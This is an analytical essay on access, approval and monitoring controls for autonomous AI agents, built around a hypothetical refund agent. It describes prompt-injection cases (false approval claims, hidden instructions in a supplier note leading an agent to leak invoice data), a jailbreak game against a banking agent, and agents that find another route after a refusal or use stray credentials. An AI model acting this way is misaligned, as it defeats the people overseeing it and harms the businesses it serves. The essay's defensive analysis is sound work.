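# Controls for AI agents as organisations give them more autonomy

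## AI agents, their growing autonomy, and the question about controls

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal that someone has set. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from text and can write instructions for other programs. A tool is anything those instructions can operate, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. Software that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy is not.

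Organisations that use AI agents place controls on them. Several of these controls are much older than agents, such as identity and access management (the systems that establish who or what is acting and which resources it may reach), human approval, spending limits and monitoring. Others come from software engineering, such as automated checks of finished work and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an action can affect). As organisations let agents do more before anyone checks their work, they can tighten the settings of these controls. It is an open question whether that is enough or whether more autonomy requires different kinds of control.

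A hypothetical retailer has an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day. The average request is for $40, so requests total about $80,000 a day, and the agent may refund up to $200 on any one request. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced similar new capabilities for customer service departments on 30 November 2026.

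### Agents and scripts

Software could pay refunds before there were AI agents. A script might refund any order under $50 that the carrier reports lost, and send everything else to a clerk. A programmer has written each branch, so an auditor can read the script and list everything it could do. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes robotic process automation, the common office version, as running predefined steps against fairly stable interfaces.

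In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define an agent partly as a system in which the language model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task is running. The result of each step feeds into the choice of the next, and two runs of the same task can take different paths. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

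Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI refund agent that a jacket arrived torn. On one run, the agent checks the order, looks at the photograph and refunds $40. On another, it also searches the customer's earlier complaints, finds a missing parcel from last month, queries the carrier and offers an exchange. Nobody specified either sequence in advance. The retailer can usefully list the agent's tools and permissions beforehand, but the list doesn't show how the agent will use them, and tests before release only sample its behaviour.

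How much of a task an agent decides for itself is partly a design choice. In November 2026 AWS presented a way for an agent to start a refund procedure without controlling it, as 최 (2026) reported in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원⋯"실행·이력 확인까지*. The agent decides when to begin and supplies the order number and the reason. The company fixes the order of the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payout, and the agent cannot skip or rearrange these steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with predefined workflows like this one and moving to agents only when the task requires decisions along the way. Fixed procedures are less flexible, however, because they have no branch for complaints their designers did not foresee.

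### Autonomy and its five stages

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person decides or checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates it from what it calls agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends on the tools the agent has. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy.

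Growing autonomy can be pictured simply as five stages. The agent first suggests actions, then acts with approval, then completes bounded tasks alone, then runs open-ended work alone, and finally works in groups of agents.

At the first stage, the retailer's agent reads the complaint and the order record and recommends a refund of, say, $40. A clerk decides whether to pay it and makes the payment in a separate system that the agent cannot reach. At the second stage, the agent prepares the payment and makes it only if a clerk approves. With 2,000 requests a day, the clerks have to make up to 2,000 decisions.

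At the third stage, the agent settles requests by itself, pays claims of up to $200 and passes larger or unclear ones to staff. People see the results only if they check afterwards. Each task still has a clear beginning and end, since the agent receives one request and gives one answer.

The fourth stage removes that boundary. The retailer might tell the agent to reduce repeat complaints while keeping refund costs down, and leave it to work for days. The agent chooses which cases to take up, whether to follow up with a carrier, when to offer a replacement and whether to write to customers who have not complained yet. The $200 limit on each refund still applies, but the retailer has not specified which tasks will involve refunds.

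At the fifth stage, several agents divide the work. One reads complaints, another checks orders, and a third makes payments. The paying agent may see only another agent's summary of the customer's message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this in a public grievance office. An attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The instruction is included in a summary and reaches the next agent with nothing to show that it did not come from the responsible official.

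### How published scales compare

The five stages are a simplification and do not exactly match the scales that researchers and companies have published. Such scales go back at least to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role, where the user may be a person or another agent. An *operator* does the planning and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any moment. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.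 To show that these levels are design decisions, Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same tools and the same research request, would work at each level. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that organisations do not have to supervise an agent less because its model has improved.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for use at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. It rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and, separately, what it may do from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent performs a single local task when a person calls it. At A2 it advises and people act. At A3 it carries out multi-step work under supervision, and each action must be approved, be reversible or have some means of limiting the damage. At A4 people set goals and constraints beforehand and no longer approve individual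 steps. At A5 people write the policies, and the agent runs operations within them. The system's capability sets the highest level available, and reviewers choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. An application that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

Two ExxonMobil systems rate higher on the scale for what they can do (C) than on the scale for what the company lets them do (A). One finds and repairs faults in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and execute open-ended repairs (C4), but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because a wrong decision about equipment in a well is hard or impossible to undo.

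Zheng and colleagues criticise the five user roles for offering no way to assess capability or reason about consequences. That seems fair, although the earlier essay already treated autonomy as a choice separate from capability. The ExxonMobil procedure adds a way to make that choice. The broader test, whether different reviewers reach similar levels across many applications, is left to future work.

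| Stage | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Nearest allowed level in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Operator | A2 |
| Acts with approval | Operator | A3 |
| Completes bounded tasks alone | Approver | A3, if the firm can reverse the action or limit the damage |
| Runs open-ended work alone | Approver or observer | A4, or A5 where people set only policies |
| Works in groups of agents | No separate role | No separate level |

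In the published scale, an "approver" is someone the agent consults only now and then, so that level is near the top. A clerk who allows or refuses every refund is not an approver in this sense and belongs to the second stage, near the bottom. More importantly, the groups of agents in the last row have no level of their own on either scale, because the number of agents is separate from how closely people supervise them. A group can work under tight supervision or none. The list includes groups as a fifth stage because they raise problems of their own.

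Other scales from 2026 differ again, and "level 4" means something different in nearly every document discussed here. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) goes from observing, through drafting and preparing actions for approval, to bounded and then high-autonomy execution, which is close to the first four stages. *CAGE-1* (2026) makes controls part of its levels. Its highest level requires continuous monitoring and policy enforcement during the work, so an agent that acts freely without them does not qualify. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five user roles as one input to a risk rating and attaches controls to each rating: audit logs at the lowest, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring in the middle, and third-party validation at the top. The list mixes stricter versions of old controls with new ones and does not distinguish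 between them.

### Why the stages are not a ladder

Microsoft's *Agentic Transformation Patterns Playbook* describes six patterns of adoption, including assistants for employees, agents that run core business processes and agents that deal with customers. It calls these patterns design choices rather than stages that a firm works through in order. By its account, most organisations pursue two or three at once. Firms that apply one framework to everything end up governing simple agents too heavily and complex ones too lightly.

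The objection is right that a firm as a whole does not have a stage. The same retailer may have one agent that only suggests wording for the legal department, another that pays small refunds alone, and a third that waits for a clerk before refunding jewellery. However, Microsoft's patterns sort agents mainly by purpose, and two agents with the same purpose can have very different freedom. A stage can still sensibly describe one task at one time.

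Organisations can also reduce an agent's autonomy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in steps and to roll them back after failures. It also advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks for now, though many deployments already aim to go further. ExxonMobil's procedure likewise allows a system to return from A3 to A2 without a new assessment of its capabilities.

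### When a control differs in kind

A retailer that lowers its refund limit from $200 to $100 changes the setting of an existing control. If it adds a check for whether the same order has already had a refund, it adds a different kind of control. Two controls differ in kind if no setting of the first gives the protection of the second while still allowing the work to continue.

A plain permission either lets an agent issue refunds or blocks them all. If it allows refunds, the agent can refund the same order twice, so no setting stops duplicates while letting other refunds through. A check that consults past payments can do this, which makes it a different kind of control. The permission cannot replace such a check, although the check could replace the permission by refusing every refund.

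The test has a weakness, because someone could extend the permission system to read the payment history and then call the duplicate check one of its settings. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues argue only that most implementations of ordinary access control cannot enforce rules about sequences of actions. The test gives a definite answer only after someone specifies what information each control receives. Whether greater autonomy requires controls that differ in kind is also disputed. *The CASE Framework* (2026) goes as far as matching each scale of agency with its own governing discipline.

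An organisation stretches an existing control when it uses it for a job it was not built for instead of adding a new one. The retailer, for example, stretches human approval if it relies on clerks who see one refund at a time to notice a fraud ring spread over three hundred refunds. Stretching is not always a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling agents within established security frameworks, since agents run on ordinary software and networks and face many of the same threats. They also warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. The controls therefore need to be examined one at a time.

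Three questions help in examining a control. The first is what it inspects, which could be the agent's identity, one proposed action, the history of actions or the finished result. The second is when it produces a decision, which could be before the work starts, before each action, during the work or after the action has taken effect. The third is what harm could still occur if the control worked perfectly.

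The third question is about remaining harm, which is the harm that can still occur when a control works exactly as designed. It excludes stolen passwords, software faults and clerks who approve without reading, because those are failures that an organisation can try to repair. The retailer's $200 limit, for example, checks the amount of each refund before it is paid. If all 2,000 requests in one day were fraudulent and each was for $200, the agent could pay out $400,000 without exceeding the limit.

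## Identity and access management

Organisations built identity and access management (IAM) for employees and long-running programs. Someone updates an employee's access when they join, change jobs or leave. A long-running program, such as a payroll service, gets an account when a team installs it and keeps that account for months or years. AI agents use the same IAM systems, because a database or payment system responds only to a caller with valid credentials.

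### One request, step by step

A customer tells a retailer that a $180 coat arrived torn, and the retailer's refund agent decides to pay. Before any money moves, the payment system has to establish what is calling it, a step called authentication. In the simplest arrangement, the agent holds an API key, a long secret string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a separate identity service checks properties the agent's program cannot choose, such as what software it is and where it runs, when the program starts.

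The identity service issues the agent a credential, a signed digital statement of the agent's identity that expires within minutes. The agent presents this credential when it opens an encrypted connection. The receiving system relies on the identity proved through that connection and ignores any name written in the request, because the agent could write another agent's name there.

The system then looks up what this identity may do. Many organisations set permissions by role. The retailer might define a refund-agent role that can read orders and issue refunds but not change prices, just as it has a role for store managers. Others write policies, which are rules about the caller, the resource and the circumstances. The system checks the request against the role or policy and allows or refuses it. It is safer to refuse any request that no role or policy permits.

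Finally, the system logs the identity, the action, the time and the decision. In Oswal and Cadeddu's version, each entry carries a signature and a mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable. Customers can export the log and check it with a separate tool. Someone who controlled both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the log and sign it again, and only a person with an earlier copy would notice. Oswal and Cadeddu also report that one of their system's checking components checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready.

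Every step succeeds for the $180 refund. The agent is the one the retailer deployed, its credential is fresh, its role covers refunds, and the log entry is accurate. But the coat was never torn, so the retailer owes the customer nothing, and none of the steps checks the coat's condition.

### Whose rights the agent uses

One way to give the agent its rights is through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The retailer could create one for refunds and let every copy of the agent use it. This is easy to set up, but the account outlasts any single task, and its log entries do not show which copy of the agent acted.

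Lending an agent an employee's login is quick, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a common pattern. But it weakens attribution, the ability to tell afterwards who did what. If a retail clerk lends the agent her login and it refunds a customer $180, the logs show the clerk making the refund. The retailer cannot tell from the record whether to retrain her or switch off the agent. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account causes the same confusion, and it can also open everything the employee can.

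A delegated token distinguishes the person from the program acting for them. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, a person agrees that a program may do certain things on their behalf, and a server issues a token that covers only those things. For example, when a customer signs in to complain, the agent could receive a token that lets it read only that customer's orders. Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for one named service. It also points to a protocol that makes the caller prove it holds a matching secret key, so a stolen token is often useless on its own.

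Oswal and Cadeddu's design uses short-lived workload identity, which identifies the running program itself. It builds on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for this purpose. Nobody has to register each copy of the program by hand, and a stolen credential soon expires.

A short-lived credential limits how long an agent can keep acting after something goes wrong. At 2,000 requests a day, the refund agent handles about 14 in ten minutes. If the retailer discovers that the agent is paying false claims when its credential has ten minutes left, the agent could still pay out up to $2,800, at the maximum of $200 per refund. A permanent API key would work until someone cancelled it. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks a kill switch on every request, so turning the switch on stops the agent at its next action.

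Verifying an agent's identity does not verify the model, written instructions and tool descriptions that its behaviour depends on. Someone can alter a tool's description without changing any code. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an agent with a compromised component would still authenticate correctly and request only permitted actions. Their analysis tools examine an agent's components, but the results do not yet affect whether the system allows a request.

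### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. To handle one complaint, the refund agent needs permission to read one order and pay one customer. Just-in-time access is a strict version of least privilege that grants those permissions when the task starts and removes them when it ends.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The available IAM systems had no procedure for fitting a credential to one agent's limited job, so by default the agents got production service accounts with far more rights than any single task required. Access reviews, in which a firm confirms that each right has a reason, then found rights that no role could justify, because the reviews were designed for employees with job descriptions and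 the agents had none.

No attacker was involved, but auditors at a regulated firm would still report excess rights as a control failure. The account covers one deployment, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is. The same cause is plausible at other firms, because most that assign permissions by role base those roles on human jobs. The firm could have fixed part of the problem with existing methods by defining a narrow role for each agent.

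Least privilege becomes harder to apply as agents gain autonomy. A retailer can list the access an agent needs to settle single refunds. If the agent's goal is to reduce repeat complaints, it might need access to carrier records, email, replacement orders or something nobody thought of. The retailer has to grant all of these rights in advance or make the agent stop and ask. Just-in-time access grants rights only when the agent needs them, but a person or system still has to judge whether it does.

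NIST adds that an agent may gain access beyond the rights it was given. While looking for a way to finish its work, it may find credentials that someone left in a file and use them. Even a perfect access system would let the agent in if those credentials were valid.

### Assumptions that agents break

Identity and access management systems generally assume that someone registers a user before it acts and knows roughly what it will do. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that agents are neither people nor ordinary services and that "the mismatch is not a matter of degree". They work at Aurite AI, which is developing a control system for agents. They report private pilots and give reasons for their design, but no measured results.

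Oswal and Cadeddu's clearest example is an agent that exists for a single task. If a retailer receives 2,000 complaints a day and starts a new copy of the agent for each one, no administrator can approve an account for every copy. Oswal and Cadeddu expect staff to skip manual approval or run agents outside the system. This is a serious problem for IAM designed around employees, but workload identity, which engineers developed for ordinary software, largely solves it.

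Actions that the model chooses at run time are harder to deal with, because a policy's author cannot list every request in advance. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any type of action that the customer has not defined and records the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to define it. It keeps one row for each type of action rather than each attempt, because an agent that keeps retrying after a refusal could otherwise fill the table. It stores the names of the action's details but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

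Agents can also create sub-agents and pass work to them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that each handover could leave a gap in accountability or let an agent gain rights. Guda and colleagues met the accountability problem in their credit system. When one agent asked another to retrieve documents and the result influenced a lending decision, the records no longer showed clearly which agent had made the decision. The lender needed to know because US law entitles refused applicants to the actual reasons. It had logs of the agents' tool calls, but at first could not match them to individual cases.

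NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that may help with such chains. The tokens carry the context of the original authorisation from one caller to the next and are meant to reduce rights at each handover. This would limit what a sub-agent could do, but would not by itself show why it chose one document over another, which is part of what the lender had to reconstruct.

Finally, anyone with access to an API can start an agent. Someone in the retailer's marketing department might use their own key to connect a model to the customer database and have it send apology vouchers. The database would accept the key, and the security team might never learn that the agent existed. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to each human one in large organisations, which suggests how hard it would be to make an inventory of agents. The ratio includes service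 accounts, keys and automated workflows as well as agents.

Discovery is the search for such unregistered agents. Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the agents that appear in code, the programs that are running and the credentials in use. An agent that exists only in code is harmless for now, while a running program whose credential appears in no code deserves immediate attention. They have written software to scan for agents, but their live system does not run it yet. Their record of refused actions cannot replace the scan, because the marketing agent never requests permission from their system and so is never refused.

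Oswal and Cadeddu concede that simpler checks inside an agent's own code are enough when the agent has a few fixed actions, stays within one organisation's systems and never has to prove its conduct to outsiders. A refund agent with three tools nearly fits this description. Their case for going beyond such checks is much stronger for agents doing open-ended work, and for a company that no longer knows how many agents it has.

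### NIST's work on agent identity

In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo put more weight on what has stayed the same. They see shared logins, permanent keys and overly broad access rights as decades-old mistakes that firms are repeating in their hurry to deploy agents. They acknowledge new problems but want the solutions to build on existing identity standards.

Like NIST, Oswal and Cadeddu use an existing standard to establish identity, and they place their additions on top of it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. Both approaches would stop the retailer from lending its agent a clerk's login. They differ mostly on what has to happen after the agent has identified itself. One reader commented below the NIST post that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

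The project behind the post began in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a demonstration at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), using commercially available technology, that would lead to a practical guide, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

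On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers. On 27 October, it published a second post in the series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

The demonstration is still only a plan. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE is taking further comments on a rolling basis and is still asking what the project should cover and whether a demonstration is the best form for it. Organisations deploying agents now can follow NIST's advice on credentials, but they cannot yet copy a tested NIST design for agents.

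### The confused deputy

A program can prove its identity, use only its own rights and still do something its owner would not have allowed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case. A company and its customers shared a machine that ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

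The compiler had authority from two sources. It used the company's authority to record statistics and should have used the customer's to write the debugging output. The operating system checked only the compiler's combined rights. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. To direct the debugging output to the billing file, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

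AI agents are more vulnerable than conventional software to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its permissions. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and strangers' messages as text. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, a customer might end a complaint by claiming that a manager has already approved a full refund. If the agent acts on that claim, the payment system will accept its refund request, though it would reject one made directly by the customer.

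Hardy's remedy works for part of the refund agent's job. If the agent reads orders with the customer's delegated token, no message can trick it into revealing another customer's address, because that token does not cover other people's orders. The remedy cannot protect the payment, because no customer has the right to pay themselves from the retailer's account. The agent has to use the retailer's authority and decide when the customer's story justifies a refund. The retailer could divide reading and paying between two agents, a form of separation of duties, but the paying agent would still depend on what the reading agent passed on.

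A customer who falsely complains that a coat is damaged can lead the agent to misuse its access rights, just as prompt injection can. Clerks can be deceived by the same lie, and retailers have never expected their login systems to prevent that.

### Per-action authorisation

Permission to use a payment system ordinarily covers every payment that system can make. Per-action authorisation is narrower because it checks each action and its details, such as the amount and recipient, against a policy before the action takes effect.

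*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one design, the Open Agent Passport, which is developed by APort Technologies, a company Uchibeke founded. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within which limits. When the model requests a tool, the software around it holds the request and sends it to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active, that it lists this kind of action and that a policy exists for that action. It then tests the details of the request against each rule and allows or denies it. The design also allows for referring a request to a person, but Uchibeke's version of the software does not yet do this. No AI model takes part in the decision, so an attacker who fools the agent has not changed the rules.

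Uchibeke's sample policy covers refunds. It requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and it denies the refund if the amount is over the limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason is not on an approved list. If the retailer sets the limit at $200 and accepts "damaged item" as a reason, the $180 refund passes. The agent itself supplies the reason code, and it will supply an acceptable one if it believes the customer.

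These rules can only compare numbers and look up entries in lists. A more elaborate check would stop many false claims by looking at the order and refusing the refund if the customer never bought a coat, paid only $60 or had already been refunded. But every record the retailer holds is consistent with this claim. The customer bought the coat for $180, the carrier delivered it, and there has been no earlier refund.

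APort tested its system with a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the hardest level, they failed in all 879 attempts, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. Uchibeke presents this as evidence that the policy engine still blocks unauthorised transfers when players have persuaded the model to attempt them.

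The comparison is less informative than it sounds because Uchibeke describes the hardest level as having no permitted capabilities and a limit of $0, which would block honest transfers as well. Elsewhere the paper describes the same level as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with the first description. At the easiest level, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. The game suggests that players could not get around the engine by talking, but the retailer also needs to know how well a policy can separate good payments from bad ones while work continues before relying on one, and the game does not show this.

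Uchibeke argues that existing identity standards establish who an agent is but not whether it may take a particular action, and wants standards bodies to recognise checks before each action as a separate category of control. For the same reason, checks on amounts and checks for duplicate refunds do differ in kind from a permission that only grants or denies access to the payment system.

However, access control has long included finer-grained forms. Attribute-based systems can base a decision on any fact they receive, including an amount. Oswal and Cadeddu write their policies in Cedar, a general language for authorisation, and NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that can describe a single payment in detail. All of these still decide whether a caller may take an action, so per-action authorisation is best understood as access control that receives more information.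 Uchibeke observes that another research group reached a similar design, which shows that engineers find it useful but doesn't make it a new category.

Agents mostly change where organisations have to enforce limits. A retailer's programmer can write a $200 limit into an ordinary refund script, and a reviewer can confirm that every payment passes through it. An agent's model chooses the amount during the run and may not follow a limit in its instructions. The retailer therefore needs to enforce the limit outside the model, at every payment, even though this adds delay and can stop the work when the checking service is down.

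Better details don't prevent every harm. Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version of the passport checks each action separately, so a series of permitted payments can add up to a loss that no single payment could cause. A cap on total spending addresses this, but neither a cap nor an access rule can establish whether the coat was torn. To find that out, the retailer needs evidence from outside its records, such as a photograph or the coat itself, and someone to judge it.

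## Human approval of single actions

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it takes effect. For the torn coat, the retailer's agent would prepare the $180 refund, and a clerk would approve or refuse it. The clerk could look at the customer's photograph to judge whether the tear is real. How well the clerk judges depends on what the prompt shows and how much time the clerk has for each request.

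### What an approver needs to see

A typical approval prompt describes only the next step, such as a $180 refund for a damaged item. To judge it, the clerk also needs to know what the retailer's policy allows, which account will receive the money, and what happened earlier in the case. The payment details should come from the payment system, because the agent's description may not match the payment the system is about to make.

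Coding agents often ask for approval without supplying this kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. The prompt might show the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Developers can review an agent's code afterwards, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of the agent's actions may never appear in that code.

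*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide when they see more context. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

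Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
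| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the result is uncertain because only 20 people used each version. After adjustment, the better arrangement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people using each of the two fullest versions approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

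Some harm would remain even if a clerk saw every relevant fact and never got tired. A customer who tore the coat on purpose can still send a genuine photograph of the tear. A fraud ring could also go unnoticed, because even the fullest prompts in the experiment showed only one task's history.

Refusing an action also stops only that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a clerk refuses a refund, the agent might offer the same customer a $180 voucher instead, and the clerk would have to recognise that as the same decision.

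### How much people can review

If a clerk spends 90 seconds on each refund, reviewing 2,000 refunds a day takes 50 hours. The retailer would need eight clerks, assuming each can concentrate on this for seven hours a day. A single clerk would have 12.6 seconds per refund, less than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took with the barest prompt. If fuller prompts doubled the review time, as they roughly did in that experiment, the work would grow to 100 hours a day.

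W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described a more general limit in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can keep an outcome within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. A clerk whose only choices are to allow or refuse a refund cannot deal properly with a customer who should get an exchange. *The CASE Framework* restates the law for people who oversee agents:

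human variety × gain from tools ≥ variety of agent behaviour

Human variety is the range of situations that people can tell apart and respond to. The gain comes from tools that extend this range, for instance by settling routine cases or summarising difficult ones. The condition has to hold at the busiest time, not just on average. If a sale triples the retailer's complaints to 6,000 a day, eight clerks who could only just keep up before the sale will fall behind.

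The quantities are much harder to measure than hours of work. Two thousand complaints about the same delayed lorry are a heavy workload with little variety, while twenty unrelated cases might be harder to judge. Somebody also has to decide which differences between cases matter. The age of the photograph might matter, for example, but the colour of the coat doesn't. The gain from a tool is no easier to measure, because a summary that saves time on most cases could leave out the one detail that would have exposed a fraud. *The CASE Framework* calls the condition testable and would block any deployment that fails it, but its empirical studies classify incidents, tools and deployments without estimating either side of the condition.

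A second version in the same paper uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It requires H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(O) is the variety of the oversight, H(A) is the variety of the agent's behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about that behaviour that remains once the oversight is known. As written, this can't serve as a test, because the right-hand side is the information shared by the oversight and the behaviour. That can never be greater than H(O), so even useless oversight passes. A usable version would set a limit T on the remaining uncertainty and require H(O) ≥ H(A) − T.

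For example, if refund cases come in eight equally common kinds and each needs a different response, the uncertainty about the right response, H(A), is three bits. A clerk choosing between two buttons can supply at most one bit, so at least two bits of uncertainty remain, however attentive the clerk is. Adding buttons for an exchange, a partial refund and a request for more evidence would help, but the clerk might still use them badly.

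### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them carefully, which researchers call approval fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

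A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgment.

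Anthropic ran a controlled experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

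Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who are. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random, and people who click quickly may have seen more prompts. It also does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. These weaknesses make the exact numbers doubtful, but about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

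People did much better in an independent, preregistered experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94.1% of the required ones.

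One likely reason for the difference is how often bad requests came up. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and seven in 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers met only one in a whole session. The studies differ in many other ways, but people who rarely meet a bad request have little reason to keep looking for one. Bad requests may also be rare for the retailer's clerks. If 1% of refund requests are fraudulent, the clerks see 20 a day among 1,980 honest ones. If they caught fraudulent requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers caught bad ones, they would stop about three of the 20, though nobody has measured the rate for refund clerks.

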